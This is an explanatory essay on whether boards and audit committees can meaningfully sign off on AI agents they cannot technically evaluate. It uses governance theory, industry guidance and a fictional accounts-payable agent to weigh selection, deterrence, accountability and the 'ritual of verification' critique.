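# Can boards meaningfully approve AI agents they cannot evaluate?

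## What a board is asked to approve, and what would make its approval count

When a board approves an AI agent, its directors, or a committee of them, formally agree in a recorded decision, called a sign-off, that the company may put the agent to work. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as paying invoices or changing code, with little step-by-step human direction. Directors routinely sign off on things they could not have built or checked themselves, but few can evaluate an agent at all, meaning judge from the technical evidence how it will behave rather than rely on what others say about it. Tapestry Networks' *Artificial intelligence and the board* (2025), an account of six meetings of audit committee chairs from large US public companies, describes one chair who admitted to being unqualified to judge AI and added that nobody else on the committee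 was qualified either. That company moved the job to a technology committee with two chief information officers on it. Only 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, according to PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation*. At companies without one, the vote stays with people in the chair's position, and it is an open question whether their sign-off amounts to oversight or only appears to.

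### Who does what in a company

A company's board of directors holds final authority over it. At listed companies, most directors work part-time and are not employees. They appoint and dismiss the chief executive, guide strategy and decide how much risk the company will accept. The full-time executives, or management, run the business and prepare what the board reads, so they know much more about it than the board does, a gap called information asymmetry. The OECD, the intergovernmental body whose corporate governance principles serve as an international standard, acknowledges in its 2023 text that directors from outside management usually lack the access to information that key managers have. It recommends that they have direct contact with people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and independent advice at the company's expense. Under the principles, directors of a company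 that relies on complex risk models should know the models' possible shortcomings, which requires much less expertise than testing them.

Boards delegate detailed work to committees. The audit committee oversees financial reporting, internal controls and auditors, and often AI risk as well. An agent that pays suppliers belongs with the audit committee because it affects both the company's cash and its accounts. *Oversight in the AI Era*, a guide by Parker, Berlin and Brown from the accounting firm PwC, urges audit committees to ask whether the company has updated its controls for agents that handle reviews and approvals that people used to do. One chair told Tapestry Networks that, given everything else on its agenda, the audit committee was "totally inadequate" for issues of this complexity. Under the OECD principles, the whole board remains responsible for the decision even when a committee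 handles the matter, unless the law provides otherwise.

Internal auditors check the company's own controls and report to the audit committee. The Three Lines Model, from the profession's international institute, the IIA, is a widely used description of who handles risk in an organisation. In the model, operating managers are responsible for the risks of whatever they run. Specialists in compliance, security or risk monitor and challenge those managers, but are still part of management and "never fully independent" of it. Internal audit is outside management and makes no management decisions, which is why people sometimes call it the board's "eyes and ears". The IIA reissued the model in July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*, this time mainly for boards.

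Internal audit provides assurance, which is a report by someone other than the responsible manager that a system or control works as claimed. Outside firms can provide it too. A favourable review of an agent by the company's own AI risk team is weaker assurance, because the team may answer to the same executives who want the project to go ahead.

### How an agent differs from ordinary software

Companies automated much of their payment work long before AI agents existed. A conventional program compares an invoice with a purchase order using rules a programmer wrote, and it gives the same answer to the same input until someone installs a new version. A committee that approves such a program can at least assume that the same program will still be running next month.

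KPMG's guide for directors, *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026), distinguishes two ways of supervising an AI agent. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the agent acts within set limits while people watch for exceptions and step in. The second arrangement requires a more reliable agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a person who reviews an AI system's output catches its mistakes before they take effect, whereas an unattended agent's mistake is the final result. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

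Agents can also give different results on the same task. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two standard tests. To measure consistency, they took the success rate *p* on each task, computed (2*p* − 1)², and averaged over tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. No model was more than modestly consistent across both tests, and rewording the instructions changed many models' results. In simulated customer service, every model's most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, although the newest models broke the rules far less often than the older ones.

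*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports the same gap. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. GPT-5 is now an old model, so those percentages are a poor guide to a current agent. The difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time still matters to a committee, because a consultant at the Tapestry Networks meetings suggested that audit chairs ask to see a demonstration, which is usually a single run.

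An AI agent can also change after a board approves it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how developers of ordinary software give each change to a component a version number, test it and explicitly adopt it, whereas a hosted AI model can start behaving differently without a change of version. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Such a provider can alter the model, its standing instructions, its safety filters or the tools it can reach, and customers may see the same name throughout. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine providers offer versioned names and five document how to keep a system on one version, so a careful customer can avoid some of these changes. But none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they receive is the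 one in the published safety evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall worked from public documents and ordinary access, so they could establish what a customer can check but not what providers control internally.

### An example: the accounts-payable agent

The following case is fictional. A company receives 4,000 supplier invoices a month, and its finance department wants an agent to handle them. The agent would compare each invoice with the order and the delivery record, and release payments of up to $25,000 without human approval. It would refer larger payments to a person. The chief financial officer gives the audit committee a twelve-page proposal with the expected savings, trial results, a list of controls and a recommendation to approve.

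If the committee meets once a quarter, the agent will process 12,000 invoices before the members next discuss it. The $25,000 cap limits each payment but does little to limit the total, which could reach $100 million a month if every invoice were at the cap. Most real invoices would be far smaller, and repeated errors are a more likely problem. An agent that misreads one supplier's new invoice format after an update may misread every invoice from that supplier, whereas a tired clerk's mistakes would be scattered.

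### Evaluating, approving and overseeing

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides any corporate decision into four steps: initiating a proposal, ratifying it, implementing it, and monitoring the results and setting rewards accordingly. Managers usually initiate and implement. Fama and Jensen argued that because managers do not bear most of the losses when a decision goes wrong, other people should control their decisions by ratifying and monitoring them. At the top of a company, those people are the board. In the accounts-payable case, the finance department initiates and implements, and the audit committee ratifies and monitors.

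Under this division, the person who ratifies a proposal need not know as much as the person who makes it. Fama and Jensen reasoned that proposals should be left to the managers with detailed knowledge because that knowledge is hard to pass from one person to another. But they expected directors to hear from several top managers about one another's proposals, and from more junior managers about the top managers. A committee that has one paper from one executive has much less information than they assumed.

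Evaluating, approving and overseeing an agent are therefore different tasks. To evaluate the accounts-payable agent, someone would run it many times on past invoices, including forged and ambiguous ones, and study where it failed. To approve it, the committee votes on the recommendation. Moldoveanu and Martin, in *Agency Theory and the Design of Efficient Governance Mechanisms*, describe ratification as a power of final approval or veto, so the vote counts only if the committee could reject the recommendation. Oversight follows approval and continues for as long as the agent is in use. The committee reviews how many payments went wrong, has internal audit take samples, and has the agent stopped if necessary. A committee may also have to oversee agents it never approved because, as KPMG warns, suppliers are building them into products that companies already use.

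Another chair at the Tapestry Networks meetings thought that a director need not be an engineer but must be able to ask the right questions. Much of the disagreement about board approval is over how far asking questions can substitute for evaluating the agent.

### Three ways a sign-off can matter

A board's approval matters if it gives the company better deployments, or less damage from bad ones, than it would have had without the vote. Approval can do this through selection, deterrence or accountability.

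Selection means that the committee rejects unsafe proposals more often than safe ones. Suppose a share *u* of proposals are unsafe, and the committee approves a share *a* of the unsafe ones and a share *b* of the safe ones. The chance that an approved proposal is unsafe is then *ua* / (*ua* + (1 − *u*)*b*). The table shows this chance for three hypothetical committees, each with 1,000 proposals of which 200 are unsafe.

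| Committee approves | Safe proposals approved | Unsafe proposals approved | Chance that an approved proposal is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% of safe, 95% of unsafe | 784 | 190 | 19.5% |
| 98% of safe, 40% of unsafe | 784 | 80 | 9.3% |
| 50% of safe, 50% of unsafe | 400 | 100 | 20% |

Without any committee, the figure would be 20%. The committee that approves 95% of unsafe proposals lowers it by half a percentage point, and 16 of the 26 proposals it refuses are safe. The committee that approves 40% of unsafe proposals cuts the figure by more than half. The committee that refuses half of all proposals, safe and unsafe alike, looks the strictest but leaves the figure at 20%, because only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects the result. The number of refusals therefore doesn't show how well a committee selects unless someone also knows which proposals should have been refused. The calculation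 also assumes that a safe proposal stays safe, but an agent that was safe on the day of the vote may become unsafe after an update.

Deterrence means that management brings better proposals because the committee might refuse them. Suppose that the prospect of facing the committee cuts the share of unsafe proposals from 20% to 10%, and that the committee then approves 98% of safe proposals and 95% of unsafe ones. An approved proposal then has a 9.7% chance of being unsafe, which is almost as good as the more discerning committee's result. Yet this committee approves nearly 98% of the proposals it sees, so its minutes would look like those of a committee that approves proposals without scrutiny.

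It is harder to explain why managers would take the trouble to make an unsafe proposal safe. If the committee approves 98% of safe proposals and 95% of unsafe ones, doing so raises the chance of approval by only three percentage points. If it approves only 40% of unsafe ones, the gain is 58 points. The review therefore deters unsafe proposals only if the committee rejects them meaningfully more often than safe ones, or if submitting one has another consequence managers want to avoid, such as a delay or an embarrassing hour of questions.

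Accountability means that someone must answer for the deployment and be able to stop it. The World Economic Forum (2026) writes, "If the agent acts, a named executive must own the consequence." Answering for an agent also requires records. Magee (2026) argues in *Ensuring Financial Integrity in an Agentic AI Workflow*, an article for the American directors' association NACD, that companies should be able to reconstruct every transaction. KPMG tells boards to ask whether management has tested the override and shutdown mechanisms.

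Accountability can be worth having even where selection fails completely. Suppose the accounts-payable agent develops a fault that affects one invoice in fifty, or 80 a month. If the responsible executive notices and switches it off within a week, fewer than 20 payments go wrong, compared with about 240 if everyone waits for the next quarterly meeting. The committee can make that difference without foreseeing the fault, but it has to decide before the vote who will monitor the agent and who can stop it without asking permission. If the executive named in the minutes has no power to halt payments, the company has only recorded whom to blame.

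### Five positions

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what a board of non-experts can achieve. Some see the sign-off as what the accounting scholar Michael Power calls a ritual of verification, meaning a check that produces comfort and legitimacy whether or not it reveals how the thing checked performs. Others hold that management decides regardless of what the board signs, because the board has formal authority, the right to decide, but real authority, effective control over the decision, usually goes to whoever has the information. Defenders of lay directors think that people who cannot evaluate a system can still approve it well. Others think nothing can replace evaluation and want technical experts on the board. Still others want directors to approve the agent's mandate, the written limits within which it may act, instead of the agent itself. The audit committee would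 then vote on the $25,000 cap and the conditions for stopping payments, and the finance department would choose the agent.

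## The case that approval is a ritual of verification

The idea that a board's approval might be a ritual comes from research on auditing. Audits have become much more common in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, and they cover medical care, teaching, environmental performance and value for money as well as accounts. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics who had worked for an audit firm, tried to explain this growth in a 1994 pamphlet, *The Audit Explosion*, and a 1997 book, *The Audit Society*. He argued that people expect more from audits than auditors can deliver, and that audits often change the audited organisation in ways nobody intended.

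Power's argument applies to an audit committee's vote even though the vote is not itself an audit, because the directors rely on other people's checks, and shareholders and regulators may be reassured by the directors' approval. If those checks reveal little about the agent, the vote gives them more authority without adding any information.

### How checking turns into comfort

Power's argument starts with a demand for accountability that nobody can fully meet. Early financial auditors looked for fraud and error, in principle by examining every transaction. As transactions multiplied, that became too expensive. *La société de l'audit*, Compernolle's French summary of Power's book, describes a dilemma between depth and scope. Auditors can compare the accounts with the company's own books or with what really happened, for many transactions or few, but every extra check costs money.

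The accounts-payable agent poses the same dilemma. To verify one of its payments, someone would have to confirm that the goods arrived, the price matched the one agreed and the bank account belonged to the supplier. Checking 4,000 payments a month at fifteen minutes each would take 1,000 hours, the work of about six full-time employees. The company would lose much of the saving it wanted from the agent.

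Auditors eased the dilemma by relying on the company's internal controls. If a company has a sound system for catching errors, the auditor can examine that system and a modest sample of transactions. The company then helps produce the evidence on which the auditor judges it. In a 1994 chapter, Power wrote that such an audit inspects "the auditee's own system for self-monitoring" instead of the activity. *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007) later quoted this passage against him.

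The committee would probably see four pieces of evidence of this kind for the accounts-payable agent. A policy requires every agent to have a named owner and an annual review. An entry in the company's register of AI systems gives the agent's purpose, owner and supplier. The risk team has rated the agent "medium", using a questionnaire that the finance department filled in. A log lists each payment's date and amount, and whether it matched the order and the delivery record.

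Suppose a fraudster copies a real supplier's invoice, changes the bank account and submits the copy just before the real invoice arrives. The copy matches the order, the goods have been delivered, and the agent pays. The policy is still in force, the register entry is still correct, the rating is still "medium", and the log records a successful match.

Checks of this kind need evidence, so people rearrange the work to produce it, which Power calls making the activity auditable. The finance department might have the agent write a reason for each payment, or have an employee click "reviewed" on each referred invoice because the policy calls for human review. Such changes can improve the work, since a written reason may help an investigator later. But the employee can click "reviewed" without opening the invoice.

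The result, in Power's account, is comfort. He wrote in the 1994 chapter that the mere "fact of audit" reduces anxiety. People settle for comfort partly because nobody can measure how much assurance an audit has produced. Compernolle explains that even auditors do not know how much certainty a given amount of work provides, which is why an audit firm's reputation matters so much. The committee has the same trouble with the "medium" rating, because it cannot tell from the word whether the risk team spent two hours or two months on it.

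Power argued that failures usually lead to more checking rather than exposing the check as empty. When a company collapses after its auditors approved its accounts, it is hard to tell whether the auditors failed or nobody could have foreseen the collapse. Regulators treat the case as an exception and tighten the rules, which preserves confidence in auditing as a whole. Compernolle calls this the dialectic of failure.

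If the company discovers the fraudulent payment, its review will probably find that nobody had required the agent to log changes of bank account. The finance department will then add a field to the log, the risk team will add a question to its form, and the committee will receive a longer paper next time. These changes may be sensible, but nobody will have checked whether the risk ratings had ever predicted anything, and the longer paper may reassure the directors more than the old one did.

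The finance department, the risk team and the directors can all be honest and hardworking, do what the policy asks of them, and still approve an agent they know little about. If Power is right, urging directors to be more diligent will not help much, because they will be reading the same documents more carefully.

### Decoupling and colonisation

Power described two ways an audit can fail the organisation it examines. In decoupling, the organisation keeps the audit separate from its real work, which goes on as before. In colonisation, the audit changes the work to suit the auditors.

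Decoupling could happen to the accounts-payable agent within months. The finance department gives the agent access to the supplier database so that it can update addresses and bank details itself. The staff who keep the AI register send the department a form every quarter, but the form has no question about access, so nobody reports the change. The committee approved the agent to match and pay invoices, but it can now also change where the money goes.

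An internal auditor could catch this by comparing the register with the live system. Means-ends decoupling, a term from the sociologists Bromley and Powell, is harder to catch. It occurs when people carry out a procedure but it is unclear whether the procedure achieves its purpose. The company might keep an accurate register, complete every questionnaire and hold every review on time without preventing a single wrong payment. An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the policy would find no problem.

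LSE's summary of Power's research describes colonisation, in which audits drew people's effort towards measurable outputs and costs and encouraged box-ticking. Suppose the committee asks what share of the agent's payments have a complete log entry, and finance managers want to report 100%. The easiest way is to have the agent reject any invoice without a purchase order number. The figure improves, but small suppliers and emergency repairers, whose invoices often lack a number, wait weeks for their money. Staff then start copying purchase orders from invoices that have already arrived, so that the agent will accept them. These orders are no longer independent evidence that someone at the company wanted the goods.

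A remedy for decoupling can make colonisation worse. A committee that suspects the register does not reflect what the agent does may ask for more measures and tie managers' bonuses to them, which gives managers more reason to shape the work around the measures. If the committee drops the measures to protect the work, it knows less about what the agent is doing.

### What an audit trail can and cannot show

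Much of the advice boards received in 2026 was about keeping better records. Magee, a company director, begins with a case much like that of the accounts-payable agent. An agent posts a transaction that ends up in the financial statements, and the audit committee asks what happened, who authorised the agent's scope and whether anyone reviewed the output. Magee says most management teams cannot reconstruct the trail, and proposes a trail with seven components, ranging from model registries to reviews of directors' and officers' insurance. Insurance does not help anyone reconstruct a payment, so the proposal seems to be partly about protecting the people who approved the agent.

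KPMG, which sells audit and advisory services, likewise wants companies to keep agents' actions traceable, explainable and available for review. Few companies seem close to that. In Corporate Board Member's *When The Audit Trail Is Only An Algorithm*, a former deputy chief auditor at IBM writes that when regulators ask how a model reached a decision, the evidence is "almost never crisp".

In accounting, an audit trail is the record of a transaction's path from the original document to the financial statements, which an auditor can follow in either direction. A good trail for the accounts-payable agent would include the invoice, the version of the model, each tool the agent used, the bank account it paid and the name of the person who set its limits. After the fraud, the company could quickly find every other payment to the same account and try to recover the money. Internal auditors could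 draw their samples from all payments, not just those the finance department chose to show them. The company could also tell the committee in Magee's example what happened and who authorised the agent's scope, but not whether anyone had really reviewed the output.

A board could not confirm from an audit trail alone that an AI agent's payment was right, because that depends on facts outside the trail, such as who owns the bank account. The trail can show that an employee clicked "reviewed" but not whether the employee looked. The agent's written reason for a payment is another output of the same system and may not describe what led to the payment. A record of last month's payments is also weak evidence of how the agent will treat a new kind of invoice or behave after an update.

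In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) divides the making of an audit trail into two steps. People first produce "primary traces", simplified and standardised records of single actions, and then combine them into an account of how the organisation performs. Power writes that a trace is "never simply 'what happened'", because it redescribes an action to suit the purpose of the account. The log line for the fraudulent invoice, for example, records a payment to a criminal as a successful match.

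Combining the traces removes more detail. Suppose the committee reads in its quarterly paper that the agent handled 99.2% of invoices without an exception. In a month with 4,000 invoices, that means 32 exceptions and 3,968 invoices without one. The fraudulent invoice is among the 3,968 because it matched, and the finance department defined an exception as a failed match.

Software does weaken one part of Power's original argument. A nurse or a teacher has to stop work to fill in a form, whereas an agent can record every action with very little extra work. A program can then test all 4,000 records overnight, for example for bank accounts that have recently changed. The company can therefore check every payment, rather than a sample, for anything the records contain. Power treats the effect of such technology as an open question. In 2019 he thought it might intensify, alter or displace audit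 trails. *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (Power, 2022) calls for research on how the thesis should change as the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance blur.

Bernhardt (2026), in another NACD article, urges boards to stop measuring systems' activity and instead oversee the outcomes agents produce. In accounts payable, those outcomes would include duplicate payments, money sent to the wrong account and complaints from unpaid suppliers. Managers can distort these figures too, but an unpaid supplier will complain whatever the log contains. Bernhardt also warns about agents that employees deploy without permission, which a trail built from the company's register would miss.

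### Maltby's objections

Maltby, an accounting scholar at the University of York, objects first to Power's use of the word "audit". Power declined to define it, writing that how people use the idea matters more than what audits "really" are. Maltby replies that almost anything then counts as evidence for the thesis, including a personal trainer's "audit" of a client's muscles. In Power's account, standards mainly give auditors something to audit. Maltby points out that product standards also help to distinguish safe electrical goods from those that electrocute people.

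This objection also applies to AI agents, because the checks behind a sign-off vary so much. Staff who send an agent 500 forged invoices may find a fault that no questionnaire would reveal. A critic who calls both the test and the questionnaire rituals overlooks this difference, which is the one that matters most to the committee.

Maltby notes that even an audit that a company commissions and pays for can produce unwelcome results, citing a 1997 audit by the accounting firm Ernst & Young that disclosed lethal dangers to Nike's workers in Vietnam. The example doesn't show how often audits find problems, and Power claims that they produce comfort whether or not they do.

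Maltby also complains that Power leaves out the investors, employees and creditors who would gain from better audits, since early warnings can help them cut their losses. An unpaid supplier has a practical reason to want someone to check the agent, whereas Power described a public that demands audits out of anxiety. Auditing has sometimes served such people well. In the mid-nineteenth century, cotton companies in Oldham in northern England had many small shareholders, who appointed amateur auditors from their own ranks and relied heavily on audited accounts in the local newspapers. By the end of the century, they had been bought out by larger investors, who preferred to rely on financial controls and inside knowledge. This history suggests that an audit is more likely to be informative when its recipients need the information and cannot get it elsewhere. A part-time director is in much the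 same position as those small shareholders, though with less money at stake.

Finally, Maltby questions the motives of audit's critics, who are largely academics, doctors and civil servants, and hears in their complaints "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". Engineers and finance managers who dismiss AI governance as paperwork may also want less supervision. That would be a reason to give their testimony less weight, but it wouldn't show that the paperwork is useful.

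The most damaging objection concerns the evidence. Compernolle observes that Power's book relies mainly on examples and rhetoric. Maltby reports that Hood and colleagues studied public management in eight countries in 2004 and found that the role of audit had declined rather than grown dramatically. They suggested that Power's thesis was "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the result one wants to explain. A study only of AI agents that had failed would have the same flaw. Even if every failure followed a recorded approval, every success might have too, so only comparing the two could show whether approval made a difference.

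### Power's concessions and his later model

In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics found in his book *The Audit Society*: its focus on the United Kingdom, its selection of cases, and its lack of a mechanism to explain why audits persist and change. He offers his 2019 model of the audit trail as an answer.

Power uses the model to explain how people who dislike a system of records come to support it. The example is a partly fictional university researcher who receives an email from a chief executive thanking her for research that helped his company. When the university has to report on the impact of its research, she reluctantly submits the email as evidence, although she finds the exercise crude. Her case gets the highest score, her dean congratulates her, and colleagues ask her for advice. Eventually she goes looking for such emails.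 Power calls the initial resistance "push" and the attraction of the records "pull". With repetition, the pull tends to outweigh the push, and people come to treat the records as plain facts about performance.

The same could happen to a finance manager with the 99.2% figure. At first the manager knows that it counts only failed matches. After a year of presenting it to the committee and being praised for it, the manager may start to call it the agent's accuracy.

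Power expects people to resist the records less where the records fit existing work, where people fear blame and where influential specialists promote them. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules on internal controls at American companies. The companies and their advisers documented those controls in far more detail than the law required. Directors who fear blame for an AI agent might similarly keep asking for more records, whether or not anyone uses them.

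But Power also thinks the Act did some good, because it eventually gave internal controls public importance they had lacked. In his model, auditing can promote a value as well as undermine it. Airline pilots, for instance, readily accept checklists, which pilots usually design and which follow the way they already work. A pilot's tick is a record, but it is also part of preparing the aircraft for take-off.

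The company could design its records for the agent in the same way. It could block payments to a changed bank account until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number already on file and noted who answered. An employee could fake the note, but filling it in honestly requires a check that would have stopped the fraud, whereas an employee can honestly click "reviewed" after a glance.

The 2019 model supplies the missing mechanism but does little to fix the other two weaknesses. Power illustrates it with a stylised story and examples from other people's research, and he presents its propositions as hypotheses for others to test. He also doubts that repetition would ever entirely suppress people's critical judgement. Because he accepts that auditing can add value, the theory alone is not enough to conclude that a particular board's approval is a ritual. That conclusion also requires evidence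 about the board and the checks it relies on.

### What would count against the ritual thesis

The claim that approval is a ritual of verification is wrong about any company whose approvals depend on how well its agents work, not just on how well the board papers are written.

A company could test Power's view with four versions of one proposal. Two would be for an agent that works well, and two for an agent with a planted fault, such as paying into changed bank accounts without checking the change. In each pair, one proposal would have a polished file and the other a patchy one. Different panels of risk staff and directors would review them, with the usual freedom to ask questions and order tests. If the panels stopped the faulty agent more often than the working one, even when its file was polished, their review would be revealing something about the agent. If only the polish affected their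 decisions, that would be strong evidence for Power's view. The company would need to repeat the test with several agents and faults before relying on the result.

Existing records allow an easier test. The company could take every agent it has approved, including those that never caused trouble, and compare their risk ratings with their later errors. If agents rated "low" misdirected as many payments per thousand as agents rated "high", the ratings would appear to be worthless. A fair comparison would have to account for the possibility that staff watch the high-risk agents more closely and so prevent their errors.

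Neither test would detect a committee that improves proposals simply because managers prepare more carefully for it. Comparing agents on either side of an approval threshold could reveal that effect. Suppose only agents that can make payments above $10,000 need the committee's approval. Agents with limits just below $10,000 are probably much like those just above it, except that nobody had to defend them before the committee. If the agents above the threshold made fewer errors on similar invoices, requiring a vote would seem to help, even if the committee had never refused an agent. Managers might distort the comparison by setting limits at $9,999 to avoid the committee, though that would suggest they expected the review to be burdensome.

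How a committee responds to a failure is also evidence of whether its approval is a ritual. In a 1994 chapter, Power called any reduction in the intensity of audit "literally unthinkable". A committee that abandoned its risk ratings because they had predicted nothing, and spent the money on tests with forged invoices, would be a counterexample. Power's theory predicts longer files and surveys in which directors report feeling well informed, so neither would count against it.

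## The case that management decides whatever the board signs

Power's criticism does not apply if the checks on the accounts-payable agent are honest and informative. Even then, management may still decide the outcome, because it chose which agent to propose, which tests to run and which results to report. The directors' vote is binding, but they have little information that would justify going against management's recommendation.

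In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this idea mathematically. Their first example of a hierarchy is a board and its management. They also observe that top executives often rubber-stamp their own divisions' projects, so the chief financial officer who presents the agent to the committee may be passing on a decision the finance department made.

### Why an uninformed board approves

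In the model, a board and its management can carry out one of several projects, or none. (Economists call them "principal" and "agent", but the agent here is management, not software.) The projects look alike at first, and at least one is so bad that neither party would choose at random. Management investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability *e*. Otherwise it learns nothing. The board investigates separately and succeeds with probability *E*.

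The board's preferred project is worth *B* to it. Management may prefer a different one because it is easier to carry out or better for someone's career, and management's favourite is worth α*B* to the board on average. In the simplest version, only two projects deserve consideration and one is worth nothing to the board, so α is the probability that both sides prefer the same one. For the accounts-payable work, the projects might be rival agents. The chief financial officer might favour the one quickest to install, while a committee that understood them all would choose the one hardest to defraud.

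An informed board picks its own favourite project, whatever management recommends. An uninformed board that blindly picked a different project from the one recommended would risk a disaster. It gets nothing if it refuses everything, and α*B* on average if it approves the recommendation. Approval is therefore its best choice whenever α is above zero, so a board can vote for a project it does not understand without being lazy or timid.

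If neither side learns anything, no project goes ahead. The board's expected benefit, before the cost of its own effort, is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Management's recommendation decides the outcome when management is informed and the board is not. If the board is informed with probability *E* and management with probability *e*, this happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, which measures management's real authority.

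Suppose that management knows what it is proposing nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9), and that the committee learns enough to judge for itself one time in ten. Management then settles 81 decisions in 100 and the committee settles 10. In the other 9, nobody knows enough to go ahead. The table gives the committee's benefit as a share of *B*, the best it could get.

| Board informed (*E*) | Management informed (*e*) | Benefit if α = 0.5 | Benefit if α = 0.8 |
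|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.505 | 0.748 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.560 | 0.776 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.520 | 0.712 |

When α is 0.5, doubling the committee's chance of being informed raises its benefit only from 0.505 to 0.56. Raising α to 0.8 instead adds more than four times as much. To match that through diligence alone, the committee would have to inform itself in 54% of cases, which is hardly possible for part-time directors. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed but suggest that a principal could raise it through recruitment, career design or rules that restrict what subordinates may do. For example, the company could make finance managers' promotion depend on fraud losses as well as on the cost of processing an invoice.

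The last row of the table accounts for how management responds to a more diligent board. Managers get the full private benefit of their favourite project only if the board does not overrule them, so a more diligent board gives them less reason to investigate. In the model, they stop where the cost of learning a little more equals (1 − *E*) times that private benefit. If this cost rises in proportion to their effort, raising *E* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers *e* from 0.9 to 0.8. That drop removes most of the gain from greater diligence when α is 0.5, and leaves the more diligent board worse off than the less diligent one when α is 0.8.

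That result applies to the search for good projects, which is what Aghion and Tirole model. But where everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement, they expect closer checking to improve behaviour. A committee therefore need not worry that managers will slacken if internal auditors check whether staff phone suppliers about changed bank accounts.

*Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) shows that an involved superior can also encourage initiative. In its model, the subordinate finds an idea and the superior investigates what it would be worth to both of them. The superior may then reject ideas that would have hurt the subordinate too. If their interests are close enough and the extra information is valuable enough, the subordinate works harder. The paper's example is Apple, whose designers found Steve Jobs's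 constant interference motivating even though he once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box. The chief financial officer doesn't want an agent that pays criminals either, and might welcome a committee that could spot one, but a committee that can only delay the proposal doesn't help in this way.

Rubber-stamping is also rational only if the possible losses are limited. In Aghion and Tirole's main model, management's preferred option never loses the board money, even when the board would have chosen differently. Suppose instead that the right accounts-payable agent would save $500,000 a year and the wrong one would lose some larger sum. A board that thinks management has an 80% chance of picking the right one should approve only if the possible loss is below $2 million. If it thinks the chance is only 50%, the limit is $500,000.

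Aghion and Tirole note in passing that an uninformed board can use its veto in such a case by withholding approval until management discloses evidence that rules out the harmful project. This works only with what they call hard information, which the board can verify once it is disclosed. The results of a test with forged invoices would qualify if internal audit could rerun the test, but a manager's assurance that the supplier is reliable would not. The claim that management decides whatever the board signs is therefore weakest where a bad project could be very costly and its faults are easy to demonstrate.

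### Pressures that give management more control

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give subordinates more real authority even though the superior keeps the formal right to decide. The most familiar is overload. A superior who supervises more people has less attention for each, so *E*, the probability that the superior is informed, falls. An audit committee that examines two AI agents a year might get to know both. If it has to examine thirty, on top of the accounts and the external audit, management will effectively decide on most of them.

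The model implies, oddly, that some overload is good for the organisation. Managers put more work into proposals when they expect little interference, and they can believe a busy superior's promise not to interfere. A superior with time to spare would be tempted to break that promise.

Urgency has a similar effect. In one version of the model, a product becomes obsolete after a fixed time, and every month the superior spends investigating is a month of lost profit. The shorter the product's life, the less the superior investigates, and a superior who trusts the subordinate enough does not investigate at all. If a better AI agent will replace the current one in a year, a three-month review uses up a quarter of its useful life. Aghion and Tirole also suggest that a subordinate might deliberately submit a project late if the superior would dislike it. A late proposal would then be a reason to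 look harder. They remark that even without such tactics, directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

Sharing the work among several superiors can also help management. Each member of a committee gets only part of the benefit of careful reading, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. But if a little reading takes little effort and thorough reading takes a great deal, five people who each read a little may find more than one person would. Splitting authority over AI between an audit committee and a technology committee gives more people a chance to object, but management may be able to play one committee off against the other.

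A company that can measure performance better can pay managers for results. Managers then work harder on their proposals, and the board has less reason to check the proposals. With strong enough incentives, managers recommend what the board would have chosen. This can go wrong with the accounts-payable agent. The company can measure the cost per invoice within weeks, but it may not discover fraudulent payments for a year. If a bonus depended on the cost per invoice, the finance department would work harder on its proposal and the committee would check it less, even though their interests would be no closer.

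Finally, a board may deliberately build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, so that managers keep bringing it ideas. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because such a board knows it would prefer something else but lets the project pass anyway.

### Why directors learn so little

People often explain weak boards by directors' motives or abilities. In *Are boards designed to fail?*, Boivie, Bednar and colleagues (2016) asked whether even qualified and motivated directors could monitor a large company continuously. They described a board as a group whose members must obtain information, process it and share it with one another, and they looked for obstacles to each task. Three of the researchers summarised the team's findings from almost 300 articles in fields such as finance, psychology and sociology in FM Magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective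 board oversight* (2016).

They identified ten barriers. Directors' other work may be too heavy, too complex, or too unlike the company's business. The board may be too large, meet too rarely, defer to the chief executive by custom, or face a chief executive who controls its agenda and influences appointments. Diversity can also be a barrier because a diverse board may take longer to develop trust, though it can draw on more information. The remaining barriers are the company's size and complexity. General Electric's part-time directors attended 13 board meetings in 2015, when the company had $117 billion in revenue and more than 300,000 employees.

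A board can fail even when its members know enough between them, because directors must share information as well as obtain it. One member of the audit committee might notice that the accounts-payable agent can edit supplier records. Another might remember from an earlier job that fraudsters often change bank details. If both keep quiet because the chief executive plainly wants the project, the committee will approve a risk it could have identified.

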